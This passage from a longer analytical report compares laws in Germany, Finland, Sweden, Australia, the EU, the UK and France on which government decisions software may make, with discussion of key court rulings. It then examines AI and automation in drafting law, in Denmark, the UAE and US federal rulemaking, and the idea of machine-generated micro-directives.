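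It is harder still to say whether officials would have done better. Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged income too, and nobody knows how many wrong debts they raised. The rise in aged care reviews might mean that the algorithm makes more mistakes than assessors did, that assessors used to correct mistakes before anyone had to appeal, or that news coverage encouraged more people to complain.

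A fair comparison would start with a random sample of completed assessments. Independent clinicians would examine each person and choose a funding level without seeing the original result. Researchers would repeat the process for people whom assessors had classified under the old system. The review due in 2027 could attempt this, but the error rates would not be directly comparable because the old home care programme had four funding levels and the new one has eight.

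## Statutes and court rulings on which decisions may be automated

The algorithm that sets aged care funding in Australia can make the final decision because Parliament gave it that power. Australia has no general law on which government decisions software may make, so Parliament decides this statute by statute. Several European countries do have general laws, which differ on which decisions may be automated.

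### Germany

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a payment notice, entirely by machine. It may do so only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment".

Section 35a uses "discretion" in the narrow sense. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a condition is met without the courts substituting their own view, such as examiners have when they mark a state examination. But German courts interpret most vague terms for themselves and treat them as having one right answer, so an agency that applies such a term has no margin, however much judgment the term requires. The section therefore protects discretion better than evaluative judgment. If a German statute paid a benefit to people at risk of poverty and the courts reviewed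 that condition in full, section 35a might not prevent an agency from automating the decision.

Section 35a also covers only acts with no person involved. It does not apply if an official approves a program's recommendation, even if the official barely read the recommendation.

Tax and social benefits, which produce a huge number of routine decisions, have separate rules that do not mention discretion. A tax office or benefits agency may automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code gives the example of a taxpayer who has written something in a free-text field provided for the purpose. A benefits agency must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the program would otherwise miss. This partly solves the problem of the ambulance in the park, because people can report unusual circumstances and the agency must consider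 them. The Australian aged care tool, by contrast, ignored some of its free-text notes.

### Finland and Sweden

Finnish agencies were already automating decisions when a parliamentary committee on constitutional law objected in 2019 that the legal basis was inadequate. Rules added to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act took effect in May 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance on the basis of the law, which rules out a system that learns its own rules from past cases. The person affected must normally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the decision, unless it grants what they asked for.

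Finland's law applies to each part of a decision separately, whereas section 35a applies to the act as a whole. For the claimant who lives with her sister, an official could judge the risk of poverty and enter the answer. Software could then check her citizenship, calculate the payment and issue the decision.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, is much more permissive. Section 28 allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. It does not mention discretion and requires no further legislation for each type of case. Swedish municipalities had to wait until 2022 to automate decisions, because local government law had allowed their boards to delegate decisions only to people.

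An agency in Sweden must still be impartial, investigate properly and give reasons. If a statute requires it to weigh a claimant's circumstances and its program cannot, the claimant can appeal and win. But the right to appeal protects only claimants who use it, and an agency could run a bad system for years before enough claimants appealed.

### Australia's disability insurance amendments

According to Brennan and colleagues' submission for the Human Technology Institute on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) bill, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions in 2024 that let computers make decisions. Parliament had added them piecemeal, many without safeguards. Brennan and colleagues knew of none that expressly authorised automating discretionary decisions until the government proposed one for the NDIS.

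The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that, under the bill, section 59B allows the chief executive of the scheme's agency to arrange for computer programs to take administrative action. Under section 59B(4), this includes action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claimant meets a requirement.

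Taken alone, section 59B(4) seems to let a program judge what a disabled person needs. The sections that follow it are much more restrictive. A program can take an action that involves judgment only after several steps:

1. Parliament or the minister designates the provision. The bill lists four, which cover older-style support plans, payments, claims and price limits. The minister can add others through an instrument that Parliament can veto, but must be satisfied that this is appropriate if the provision involves judgment.
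2. The chief executive approves the use of a program in writing and cannot delegate this task.
3. The chief executive writes a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists particular circumstances and the result that must always follow from each.
4. Under section 59D(3), the chief executive must be satisfied that those circumstances are "sufficiently objective in nature" for a program to detect.
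5. The agency publishes the proposed instrument seven days before the chief executive makes it, and the final version goes on a public register.

The program then compares each case with the list, applies the listed result if the case matches, and otherwise sends the case to a person. In the memorandum's example, a program might approve a claim for assistive technology if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the participant's plan. A claim that fails any of these tests would go to an official, who could still approve it.

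The program therefore applies a judgment that the chief executive has made in advance about everyone in the same listed circumstances, without making one about the individual. The instrument turns part of a standard into a rule and leaves the rest as a standard.

### What became law

Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The automation provisions took effect on 27 August.

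The seven-day publication requirement came from an amendment that the House of Representatives agreed to on 1 July, which the memorandum already takes into account. The Australian Government lists further amendments moved in the Senate on 18 August, but none concerns automation, so the broad permission in section 59B(4) and the objectivity limit in section 59D(3) both appear to have become law unchanged. *PWDA's What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next (2026)*, a guide from the advocacy organisation People with Disability Australia, is consistent with this. It reports the government's position that automated systems can make only decisions based on clear and objective rules, and that matters requiring judgment must go to a person.

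A notice of an automated action must state that a computer program took the action. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the chief executive found to be wrong. The chief executive must also take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that programs do only what the chief executive could lawfully do, but failing to take those steps does not invalidate the programs' decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing defends this last provision as necessary because a single lapse could otherwise put the validity of thousands of daily payments in doubt. Courts can still review a decision on other grounds.

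### The government's reasons

The best practical argument for the amendments is the volume of claims. The scheme's agency processes more than 660,000 a day, which the department says staff could not do by hand. Computers already handled many of these claims, so the amendments were partly meant to give existing practice an express legal basis.

The department also has a good reason not to limit automation to provisions that require no judgment. Section 45A forbids the agency to pay a claim unless the chief executive "is satisfied" that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so a law against automating decisions that depend on a state of mind would stop a program from checking whether a claim met the deadline. Drafters use such wording throughout Australian legislation, often for conditions that can be verified by checking a date.

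The choice of section 33 is harder to defend. The department wants programs to sort supports into predefined groups, as section 33 requires, but the amendments designate the whole section, which governs the contents of a participant's plan more generally. Only the objectivity limit and the chief executive's caution restrict programs to sorting supports.

### The Human Technology Institute's objections

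Brennan and colleagues accept that automation could make the scheme faster and better, but they object that the law authorises automation first and leaves officials to set most of the limits. They recommend that programs generally should not exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments or form states of mind, except where this clearly benefits the person affected. If a program is to handle the objective parts of such a decision, they say Parliament should specify those parts in the statute.

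The instrument that lists the objective circumstances goes on a public register, but Parliament cannot veto it. Parliament can veto the minister's designation of more provisions, but the power to designate extends to the whole Act, so in theory successive ministers could automate the entire scheme. The department replies that it deliberately left out provisions whose preparatory work was unfinished. Brennan and colleagues think this is a reason to return to Parliament when the work is done.

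They also criticise the power to correct mistakes. The chief executive may replace a program's action with one that is "correct or preferable", but may not delegate this power to staff. If one claim in 10,000 were wrong, one person would have 66 mistakes a day to consider, and the law does not require the chief executive to consider any particular request. The department says that keeping these powers with the chief executive makes that person accountable for automation. Participants can still complain to the agency and seek a review where the Act already provides one, but the amendments do not create a right of review for automated actions that had none.

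A related complaint was that the examples in the original explanatory memorandum all involved rejecting claims. The revised version adds the automatic approval of assistive technology but keeps several examples of rejection. A wrong approval costs the scheme money, while a wrong rejection can leave someone without a wheelchair part. A program that could approve claims but had to refer every possible refusal to an official would avoid wrongly rejecting claims, but it would create much more work for staff.

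UTS (2026), the institute's parent university, warned in June that the bill would let a program decide a person's support needs and access to funding. Section 59D(3) makes this unlikely as long as those questions remain matters of judgment. But the way they are decided will change from April 2027, when an assessor will interview participants using a standard tool and a "budget method" set out in rules will convert the results into funding. The method can specify levels of need, an amount for each level and a maximum. Once an assessor has assigned a person's needs to a level, finding the amount is arithmetic. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that staff will not be able to change the resulting budget, only to request a new assessment.

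The department has not yet designated the provisions on these new plans. It expects computers to at least help with the calculations, and says it will decide on further automation after consulting the states and territories.

### The Chaney bill

On 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS amendments became law, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to regulate automated decisions across the federal government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes three main elements of the bill: transparency about where agencies use automation, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review.

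In Chaney's description, the line depends on risk rather than discretion, and a decision can involve one without the other. Checking whether a participant has missed a deadline requires no judgment, but the result could cost the participant thousands of dollars. Choosing between two equally good meeting dates is discretionary, though almost nothing is at stake. A law based on risk would put a person in charge of the first decision and leave the second to software. Someone would then have to define "high-risk", which itself requires judgment.

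Chaney's bill would apply the same standard to the NDIS, unemployment benefits and aged care, which would meet the Robodebt inquiry's main recommendation on automation. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the government had still not committed to such safeguards. A bill from an independent member has little chance of passing without government support.

### Data protection law in the EU

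The EU's main restriction on automated decisions comes from privacy law and covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether or not the decision involves discretion, so using software to calculate a pension by a fixed formula requires a justification, as does using it to estimate someone's character.

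Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Public authorities normally rely on the third, so Article 22 applies alongside national laws such as section 35a. Sweden's one-sentence permission can be criticised for containing no safeguards of its own, though Swedish authorities can point to the duties and rights of appeal elsewhere in the Act.

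The word "solely" creates an obvious way to avoid Article 22, which is to have software produce a score and an employee make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

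The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The judges noted that, on SCHUFA's argument, the person might get no explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

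The ruling's test is what the person actually does rather than their job title, which fits the evidence that reviewers often approve whatever a machine recommends. It sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An official who follows a good system in 95 percent of cases may have checked each one and agreed, or may have checked none. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what happened in the other 5 percent, or what the official did when the system was wrong.

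### The UK's regime since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles on 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new ones generally permit them if the organisation provides safeguards.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". To decide whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability.

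Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including data about health, ethnicity and religion. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest. Many benefit claims include medical evidence, so these limits will apply to some of the decisions governments would most like to automate.

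Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. These could prevent organisations from presenting a quick click as a review, or they could declare that some brief form of review is enough, in which case the safeguards would no longer apply to decisions reviewed that way.

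None of this gives a public body the power to use software. An agency can comply with Articles 22A to 22D and still act unlawfully if Parliament gave the decision to an official. Sales advises public bodies to ask first whether Parliament did so.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In 2018 an Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, lost a court case because nobody had thought about the contents of a letter the tax office sent him. The tax office had written that it would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which it said included the interest on his debt. A computer system had produced the letter from a template after an officer entered some details. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

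In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, Pintarich argued that a letter from the tax office was a decision to excuse him from the remaining interest, and that the office had to honour it. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court disagreed. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter appeared to express such a conclusion, but no officer had considered whether to excuse the interest.

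Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with how governments work. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) quotes his remark that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". Kerr thought it would undermine good administration if an agency could send someone a formal letter and later deny that it had decided anything.

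The dissent seems better suited to automated government. On the majority's approach, an agency could disown a favourable result from its own computer after the person had relied on it. Someone refused by the same computer might struggle to appeal, because appeal rights usually require a decision. But the majority had a point in this case, because the officer did not intend to give up a large sum of public money, and a rule that bound the government to every faulty template could be expensive. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends, because the case concerned a faulty letter rather than a system built to decide claims.

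Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a computer's action counts as a person's. The NDIS amendments do this in section 59B(5), which treats a program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's. A participant whose claim the program refuses can therefore challenge the refusal like any other.

Even after the program approves a participant's claim, the chief executive can replace the approval if satisfied that it was not correct or preferable, and can backdate the change to the date of the original action. The department describes this power as a protection for participants, and in many cases it will be. But it could also put someone in Pintarich's position, with an official-looking approval that the agency later takes back. Brennan and colleagues proposed that an official should need clear grounds to replace a favourable decision with a worse one.

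### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

The rule against fettering discretion is much older than government computers. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a 1970 House of Lords case, a ministry had power to pay grants towards the cost of industrial equipment. Its policy was to refuse grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost about £20, so the ministry refused to pay a grant for them.

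British Oxygen lost. The judges accepted that a ministry with a great many applications can have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it does not "shut its ears" to an applicant with something new to say. In this case, the ministry had listened to the company's arguments before refusing its application.

A program could apply the £25 policy perfectly, but it could not consider an applicant's argument for an exception. An agency that automates a discretionary decision without special statutory authority therefore needs to let applicants reach an official who can depart from the policy and knows that this is allowed. When Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling unemployment payments, the software cancelled payments before officials could consider whether to do so.

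Parliament can change the doctrine by statute, and the NDIS amendments come close to doing so. The chief executive must specify circumstances in which a judgment must "always" go one way, which is what the court in British Oxygen warned officials against. The chief executive can still act personally in any case, but a participant whose claim matches a listed refusal has no right to require this.

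The word "always" also protects participants, perhaps more than "objective" does. An income of less than $600 a week after rent is objective, and a program could detect it. But a chief executive who considered the woman with a low income and three houses could not honestly be satisfied that everyone below that line counts as at risk of poverty. The list should therefore be short, because few circumstances settle a question of judgment whatever else is true. It will stay short only if chief executives take "always" seriously, because 660,000 claims a day put pressure on them to lengthen it.

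The argument about fettering is different for a language model, which need not follow a fixed policy and can respond to something new in an applicant's letter. A court might accept that the agency had been willing to consider new information, but the agency would still need legal authority to let a model decide.

### France and self-learning systems

In 2018, the French Parliament widened the circumstances in which an administration may base an individual decision on an algorithm alone. Opponents challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect. The Council upheld it that June, largely because of its safeguards. The administration has to tell people that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features if they ask. It may not use sensitive data, and it may not rely on an algorithm alone to decide appeals that people bring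 to it. If it cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone.

The Council added its own condition that the responsible authority must understand and control the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system reached its result. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

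The Council's limit depends on the type of system used, while section 35a depends on the type of decision being made. A fixed program that applies a crude formula to a sensitive matter could satisfy the Council, but a self-learning system could not, even if its task were trivial and it made fewer mistakes.

Most statistical models and language models do not learn while they decide cases, and each released version stays the same until the next update. If an authority tests and approves each version, the ban on self-revising algorithms may not apply. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle. An authority does not meet this duty by merely passing on the explanation a model generates for its own output. Interpretability research could eventually remove this obstacle, but the authority would have to be able to explain an individual refusal to the person affected, and a general description of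 the model would not be enough.

### What an official must find out before signing

Where the law requires a human decision, English courts can ask whether the official knew enough to make it. The official's duty to be informed is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish them. The minister could give such an order only if satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

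An official who signs an AI system's recommendation has the same duty. Suppose a system recommends refusing the claimant who lives with her sister, and shows the official only a risk score of 22 out of 100. He has to decide whether she is at risk of poverty, but he cannot tell from the score whether the system had data on her medical costs or treated her sister's home as permanent housing. If he signs without opening the file, she can argue that he failed to inquire. If the system gives him a summary that leaves out her letter, that argument is weaker against him personally, but she can still use it to challenge the decision, because the agency chose what to show him.

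The duty concerns what an official knew, which is easier to prove than what he was thinking. But English courts generally let the official choose how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have stopped there. An agency could answer that relying on a well-tested system was reasonable and that nobody can reread every document in thousands of files. The strength of that answer depends on whether the agency tested the system on cases like the claimant's.

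The Court of Appeal dealt with a similar failure in 2020, in Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition in public places. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The police had never satisfied themselves that the software was unbiased, and the manufacturer had declined for commercial reasons to reveal its training data. The court found no proof that the software was biased, but held that the police had broken the law by not doing enough to find out. A public body that buys software it cannot examine may therefore be unable to make the inquiries the law requires.

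### Whether discretion is a workable place for the line

Most statutes mix questions of fact with questions of judgment, so the effect of a rule that allows or bars automation based on discretion depends on how lawmakers divide the statute into separate decisions. The table shows whether each legal system would probably let software alone decide that a claimant is not at risk of poverty, if that system offered the benefit for citizens at risk.

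| Law | Could software alone decide? |
|---|---|
| Germany, general rule | Only if another provision permits it and the agency has no margin of assessment |
| Germany, social benefits | Yes, unless something in her case calls for an official |
| Finland | No, if the question needs case-by-case consideration, but software could complete the decision after an official had answered it |
| Sweden | Yes, subject to her right of appeal |
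| EU GDPR, which also applies in the three countries above | Only under an exception, usually a law that authorises it and protects her rights |
| UK GDPR | Yes, with safeguards, but under stricter conditions if it uses her health records |
| A law like Australia's NDIS amendments | Only if her circumstances match a listed, objective pattern |

The German general rule is simple to state, but it can allow too much automation or too little. It may permit automating a difficult judgment because courts review that judgment in full, and it forbids automating an entire act because one minor element, such as the date for a first payment, is discretionary. A ban on automating "states of mind" would be worse, because it would cover deadlines.

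Finland and Australia avoid much of this by sorting conditions or circumstances instead of whole decisions, which suits the mixed provisions that coders found when they translated statutes. But someone has to do the sorting, and that person's view of what is objective then governs every case. In the department's example, a program checks whether a piece of equipment is "consistent with" a participant's plan. This is a simple comparison if the plan names the equipment, but if it says only that the participant wants to cook independently, somebody has to judge whether a talking kitchen scale would help.

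Sorting in advance also fails when an unusual case fits a listed pattern. The Australian scheme sends a case to a person only when it matches nothing on the list, so the ambulance would match "vehicle in the park" and no person would review it. German tax law handles this better, since anything a taxpayer writes in the designated field can take the case out of the automated process. Such a field would be cheap to add to the Australian system, but many applicants might use it, and the agency would have to employ people to read what they wrote.

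Laws based on the effect of a decision, such as Article 22 and Chaney's proposal, need a test of whether human involvement is real, but not a theory of discretion. The SCHUFA and Tameside rulings supply parts of that test. An auditor could investigate how often an agency's officials depart from the recommendation, what they see before they sign and whether they have the authority to refuse. These are questions of fact, whereas lawyers could argue indefinitely about whether "reasonable and necessary" leaves a margin of assessment.

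Unlike the others, a line based on discretion bars an agency from quietly using a formula where Parliament asked for judgment in the individual case. But it binds only the agency. Parliament, or a minister with power to make rules, can remove that judgment from the law by replacing the assessment of a person's needs with a score and a table of amounts. Even section 35a would then permit full automation, because no discretion would be left. Anyone who thought the table unfair would have to take that up with Parliament or the minister.

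## Using AI and automation to write or change the law

Lawmakers can make a decision easier to automate by taking the judgment out of it. Since 2018, Denmark has required its ministries to consider doing this for every new bill. Other governments have begun to use AI to draft laws and regulations. Some legal scholars expect a further step, in which a legislature sets only a broad goal and software works out what each person has to do.

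### Denmark's digital-ready legislation

In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", meaning that public bodies can administer it wholly or partly by computer. The agreement, published by the Danish Agency for Digital Government (2018), promised more uniform case processing and respect for citizens' legal rights. As part of the background, Olsen explains in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone* that rules on collecting debts had set different fees, routes of appeal and powers to withhold wages, and that the data on individual debts were incomplete.

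Since July 2018, ministries have had to assess each bill against seven principles, which include simple rules, shared definitions and the possibility of automated case processing. A ministry that departs from a principle must explain why in the notes to the bill.

The agency's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) contrasts the condition "majority of the year", which leaves room for interpretation, with the kind of wording the agency wants, "more than 250 calendar days per year", which a computer can check. The second condition is clearer, but it is also stricter. A majority of a year is 183 days, so a person who spends 200 days a year in Denmark would probably meet the first condition but would fail the second. A drafter could have removed the vagueness by writing "at least 183 days". A member of parliament could easily mistake the change to 250 for a technical clarification.

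The guidance recommends keeping discretion for questions such as how often a child should see each parent after a divorce. Elsewhere, it suggests studying officials' past decisions, turning the patterns into fixed criteria, and keeping discretion for a "residual group" of people who do not fit them. A ministry might find, for example, that officials nearly always accept that a claimant with no savings and less than $300 a week after rent is at risk of poverty. The statute could then entitle everyone in that position to the benefit and let an official decide the case of the woman who lives with her sister. This resembles the list of objective circumstances in Australia's disability scheme, except that parliament would have voted on the criterion. Basing criteria on past decisions would also write officials' habits, including any bad ones, into the statute.

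Redrafting can also change who is responsible for a violation. Danish cities restrict older diesel lorries, buses and vans to reduce air pollution. Police used to look for a sticker on the windscreen, which made checks rare and fairly random. Under a newer law, cameras read number plates and a computer looks up the vehicle's age and filter in a register. The register shows who owns a vehicle but not who was driving it, so the law makes the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility. The rule is reasonable for vans, which mostly belong to businesses that choose their drivers, but parliament changed who is liable partly because of what a camera can prove.

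### What Denmark gained and lost

There is little evidence on the policy's results. In the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021), most of the senior officials interviewed, who were responsible for drafting, thought the policy had made some difference to citizens' rights, efficiency and everyday convenience. The percentages in the agency's chart are all multiples of one-seventh, so it may have interviewed only seven officials. The agency was evaluating its own policy, and officials' impressions cannot establish whether decisions became more accurate.

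The officials added that the policy often comes too late to matter much, because parties settle the main points in negotiations before anyone drafts a bill. This is partly reassuring, since politicians still make the large choices. But parties rarely negotiate over details such as whether "majority" should mean 183 days or 250. Drafters are more likely to settle those, with computers in mind.

Gøtze's (2024) study of the Danish policy accepts that it makes administration more efficient and promotes equal treatment, but raises a concern about the rule of law when objective criteria replace open-ended discretion. Someone who spends 200 days a year in the country could argue under the old wording that this is enough. They can still appeal under the new wording, but can dispute only the number of days.

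### The United Arab Emirates' legislative system

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to have AI propose changes to the law, unlike Denmark, where people still write it. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Cabinet approved an AI system in April 2025 that will connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system is supposed to track how laws affect people and the economy, find gaps and inconsistencies, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent.

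A month later the General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) described the system to officials in more detail. It would help at every stage, from coming up with the idea for a law to drafting it, simulating its effects and measuring what happened afterwards. It would also enforce laws "immediately" through direct links to government databases. Human legislators would approve and issue the laws.

The system is still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a November speech in which Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, said the government hopes to release the system to public bodies and legislators in 2027. She also said specialists will review its drafts. The 70 percent figure is therefore a target the government announced before it had built the system.

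The Cabinet has already adopted a separate tool for its own meetings. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that 32 AI assistants will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact and make recommendations to ministers. Recommending whether to adopt a policy is closer to making a political choice than drafting its wording is.

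Under the UAE's constitution, the Cabinet prepares federal laws and the President issues them with the approval of the rulers of the seven emirates. The Federal National Council, a largely advisory parliament, debates bills but cannot ultimately block them. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a decree-law in December barred AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and required humans to review the decisions and recommendations that AI generates.

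Human review may not be enough to catch a mistake that affects every stage. If the system's data on living standards left out domestic workers, its forecast of a law's effects would probably leave them out too, and so would its later report on whether the law had worked. The forecast and the report would then agree, so a specialist who compared them might not notice the omission.

### US regulations drafted with Gemini

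US federal agencies make regulations under powers given to them by Congress. An agency normally publishes a proposal with its reasons, invites public comments and then issues a final rule. A court can set the rule aside if the agency did not reason properly.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 staff that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He typed in a topic someone in the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, as one employee recalled, lacked the actual text of the regulation.

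The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a complete proposal should be ready for White House review within 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said, "We don't even need a very good rule." He wanted rules that were "good enough". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

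Staff worried because the department's rules keep aircraft flying and stop gas pipelines from exploding. They would have to catch the model's mistakes, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. But it is unclear how far the plan went. Two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it mostly marketing.

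A newer model would probably remember to include the regulation, but it would not fix another problem with the demonstration. The presenter described most of a rule's preamble as "word salad", though the preamble is where an agency gives its reasons, and courts judge the rule largely by what the preamble contains. If a model writes a plausible reason that no official had in mind, the public has to respond to an argument that did not lead to the rule.

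ProPublica also describes a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, which proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Software would draft the documents and attorneys would edit them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it must for making one. A target of half the rules is set before any such explanation exists, since nobody can know that half are unnecessary until someone has examined them. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI will make such decisions harder to explain and defend.

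Agencies also use AI to analyse public comments on their proposals. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way, because agencies generally cannot explain how the software reached its conclusions.

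Sorting comments by subject could help staff find the important ones among thousands. Sorting by sentiment is less useful because US rulemaking is not a vote. Suppose a farmer supports a residence rule but objects that a 250-day limit would exclude seasonal workers. The software may record her as a supporter, but the agency has to answer her objection if it is significant.

It may also be hard to find out later what AI contributed to a rule. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports National Archives guidance that agencies need not keep records of AI use for "personal convenience". That phrase could cover an official who privately asks a chatbot to suggest a threshold, depending on how agencies read it.

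### A separate instruction for each driver

With both Danish redrafting and AI drafting, a person can at least read the law before it takes effect. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) describes a system in which this would no longer be possible. Casey and Niblett expect lawmakers to enact complex goals, which machines would translate into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for every possible situation.

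A driver today has to obey a fixed speed limit or judge what speed is reasonable. With micro-directives, the legislature might instruct software to minimize the combined cost of accidents and travel time. The software would calculate the legal speed at each moment from the weather, the traffic, the car and perhaps the driver's record, and show it on the dashboard. The driver would have an instruction as clear as a fixed speed limit and as well suited to the circumstances as a good judge's ruling.

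In a later paper on contracts, Casey and Niblett compare the idea to a self-driving car, in which the passenger chooses the destination and the car works out the direction, speed and lane. On this view, the lawmaker chooses the goal and the rest is technical, but even in a simple case the goal does not determine the speed.

Suppose the software has to choose a speed limit for a ten-kilometre stretch of road, and it values a driver's time at $20 an hour. One trip in ten million ends in a death at 50 kilometres per hour, two at 60, and four at 70. For each speed, the software adds the cost of the driver's time to the expected cost of a death, which depends on the dollar value the law assigns to a life.

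| Speed (km/h) | Cost of time | Total if a life counts as $1 million | Total at $5 million | Total at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4.00 | $4.10 | $4.50 | **$5.00** |
| 60 | $3.33 | $3.53 | **$4.33** | $5.33 |
| 70 | $2.86 | **$3.26** | $4.86 | $6.86 |

The cheapest option in each column is in bold. With the same goal, road and data, the software would order the driver to do 70, 60 or 50 depending on a number an engineer could enter in a settings file. Choosing that number is lawmaking because it determines how many people will die in exchange for shorter journeys.

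The value of time raises a similar question. If the software used each driver's wage, someone who earned $60 an hour would get a speed limit of 70 where someone who earned $20 would get 60, even with a life valued at $5 million. Legislatures might approve a goal that produced higher speed limits for the rich, though few would openly vote for those limits.

Someone also has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. Sensors cannot always distinguish a wet road from an icy one. If the software slows cars whenever there is a 1 percent chance of ice, it will delay many drivers when there is no ice. If it waits until ice is 50 percent likely, some drivers will be officially told to drive too fast. Better sensors would reduce both kinds of error, but people would still have to decide how many delays are acceptable to prevent one crash.

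Supporters can reply that ordinary speed limits involve the same trade-off without stating it. This is true, and a legislature that had to state how much it values a life would be more honest than most are now. But members often agree on a law because they do not have to agree on its goal. Some members vote for a limit of 50 for safety and others for quiet, but someone must specify how much each is worth before a machine can optimise the limit.

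*Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (Eliot, 2020) raises the separate problem of commands that fail in unexpected conditions. Kolt similarly expects that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on legal work. A faulty estimate of braking distance would affect every car that received it, rather than the single journey affected by one driver's bad judgment.

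### Negotiating with the makers of compliance software

Companies already sell software that people use to find out what the law requires of them. In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, Morse (2019) asks what would happen if governments enforced the law against these companies instead of their customers.

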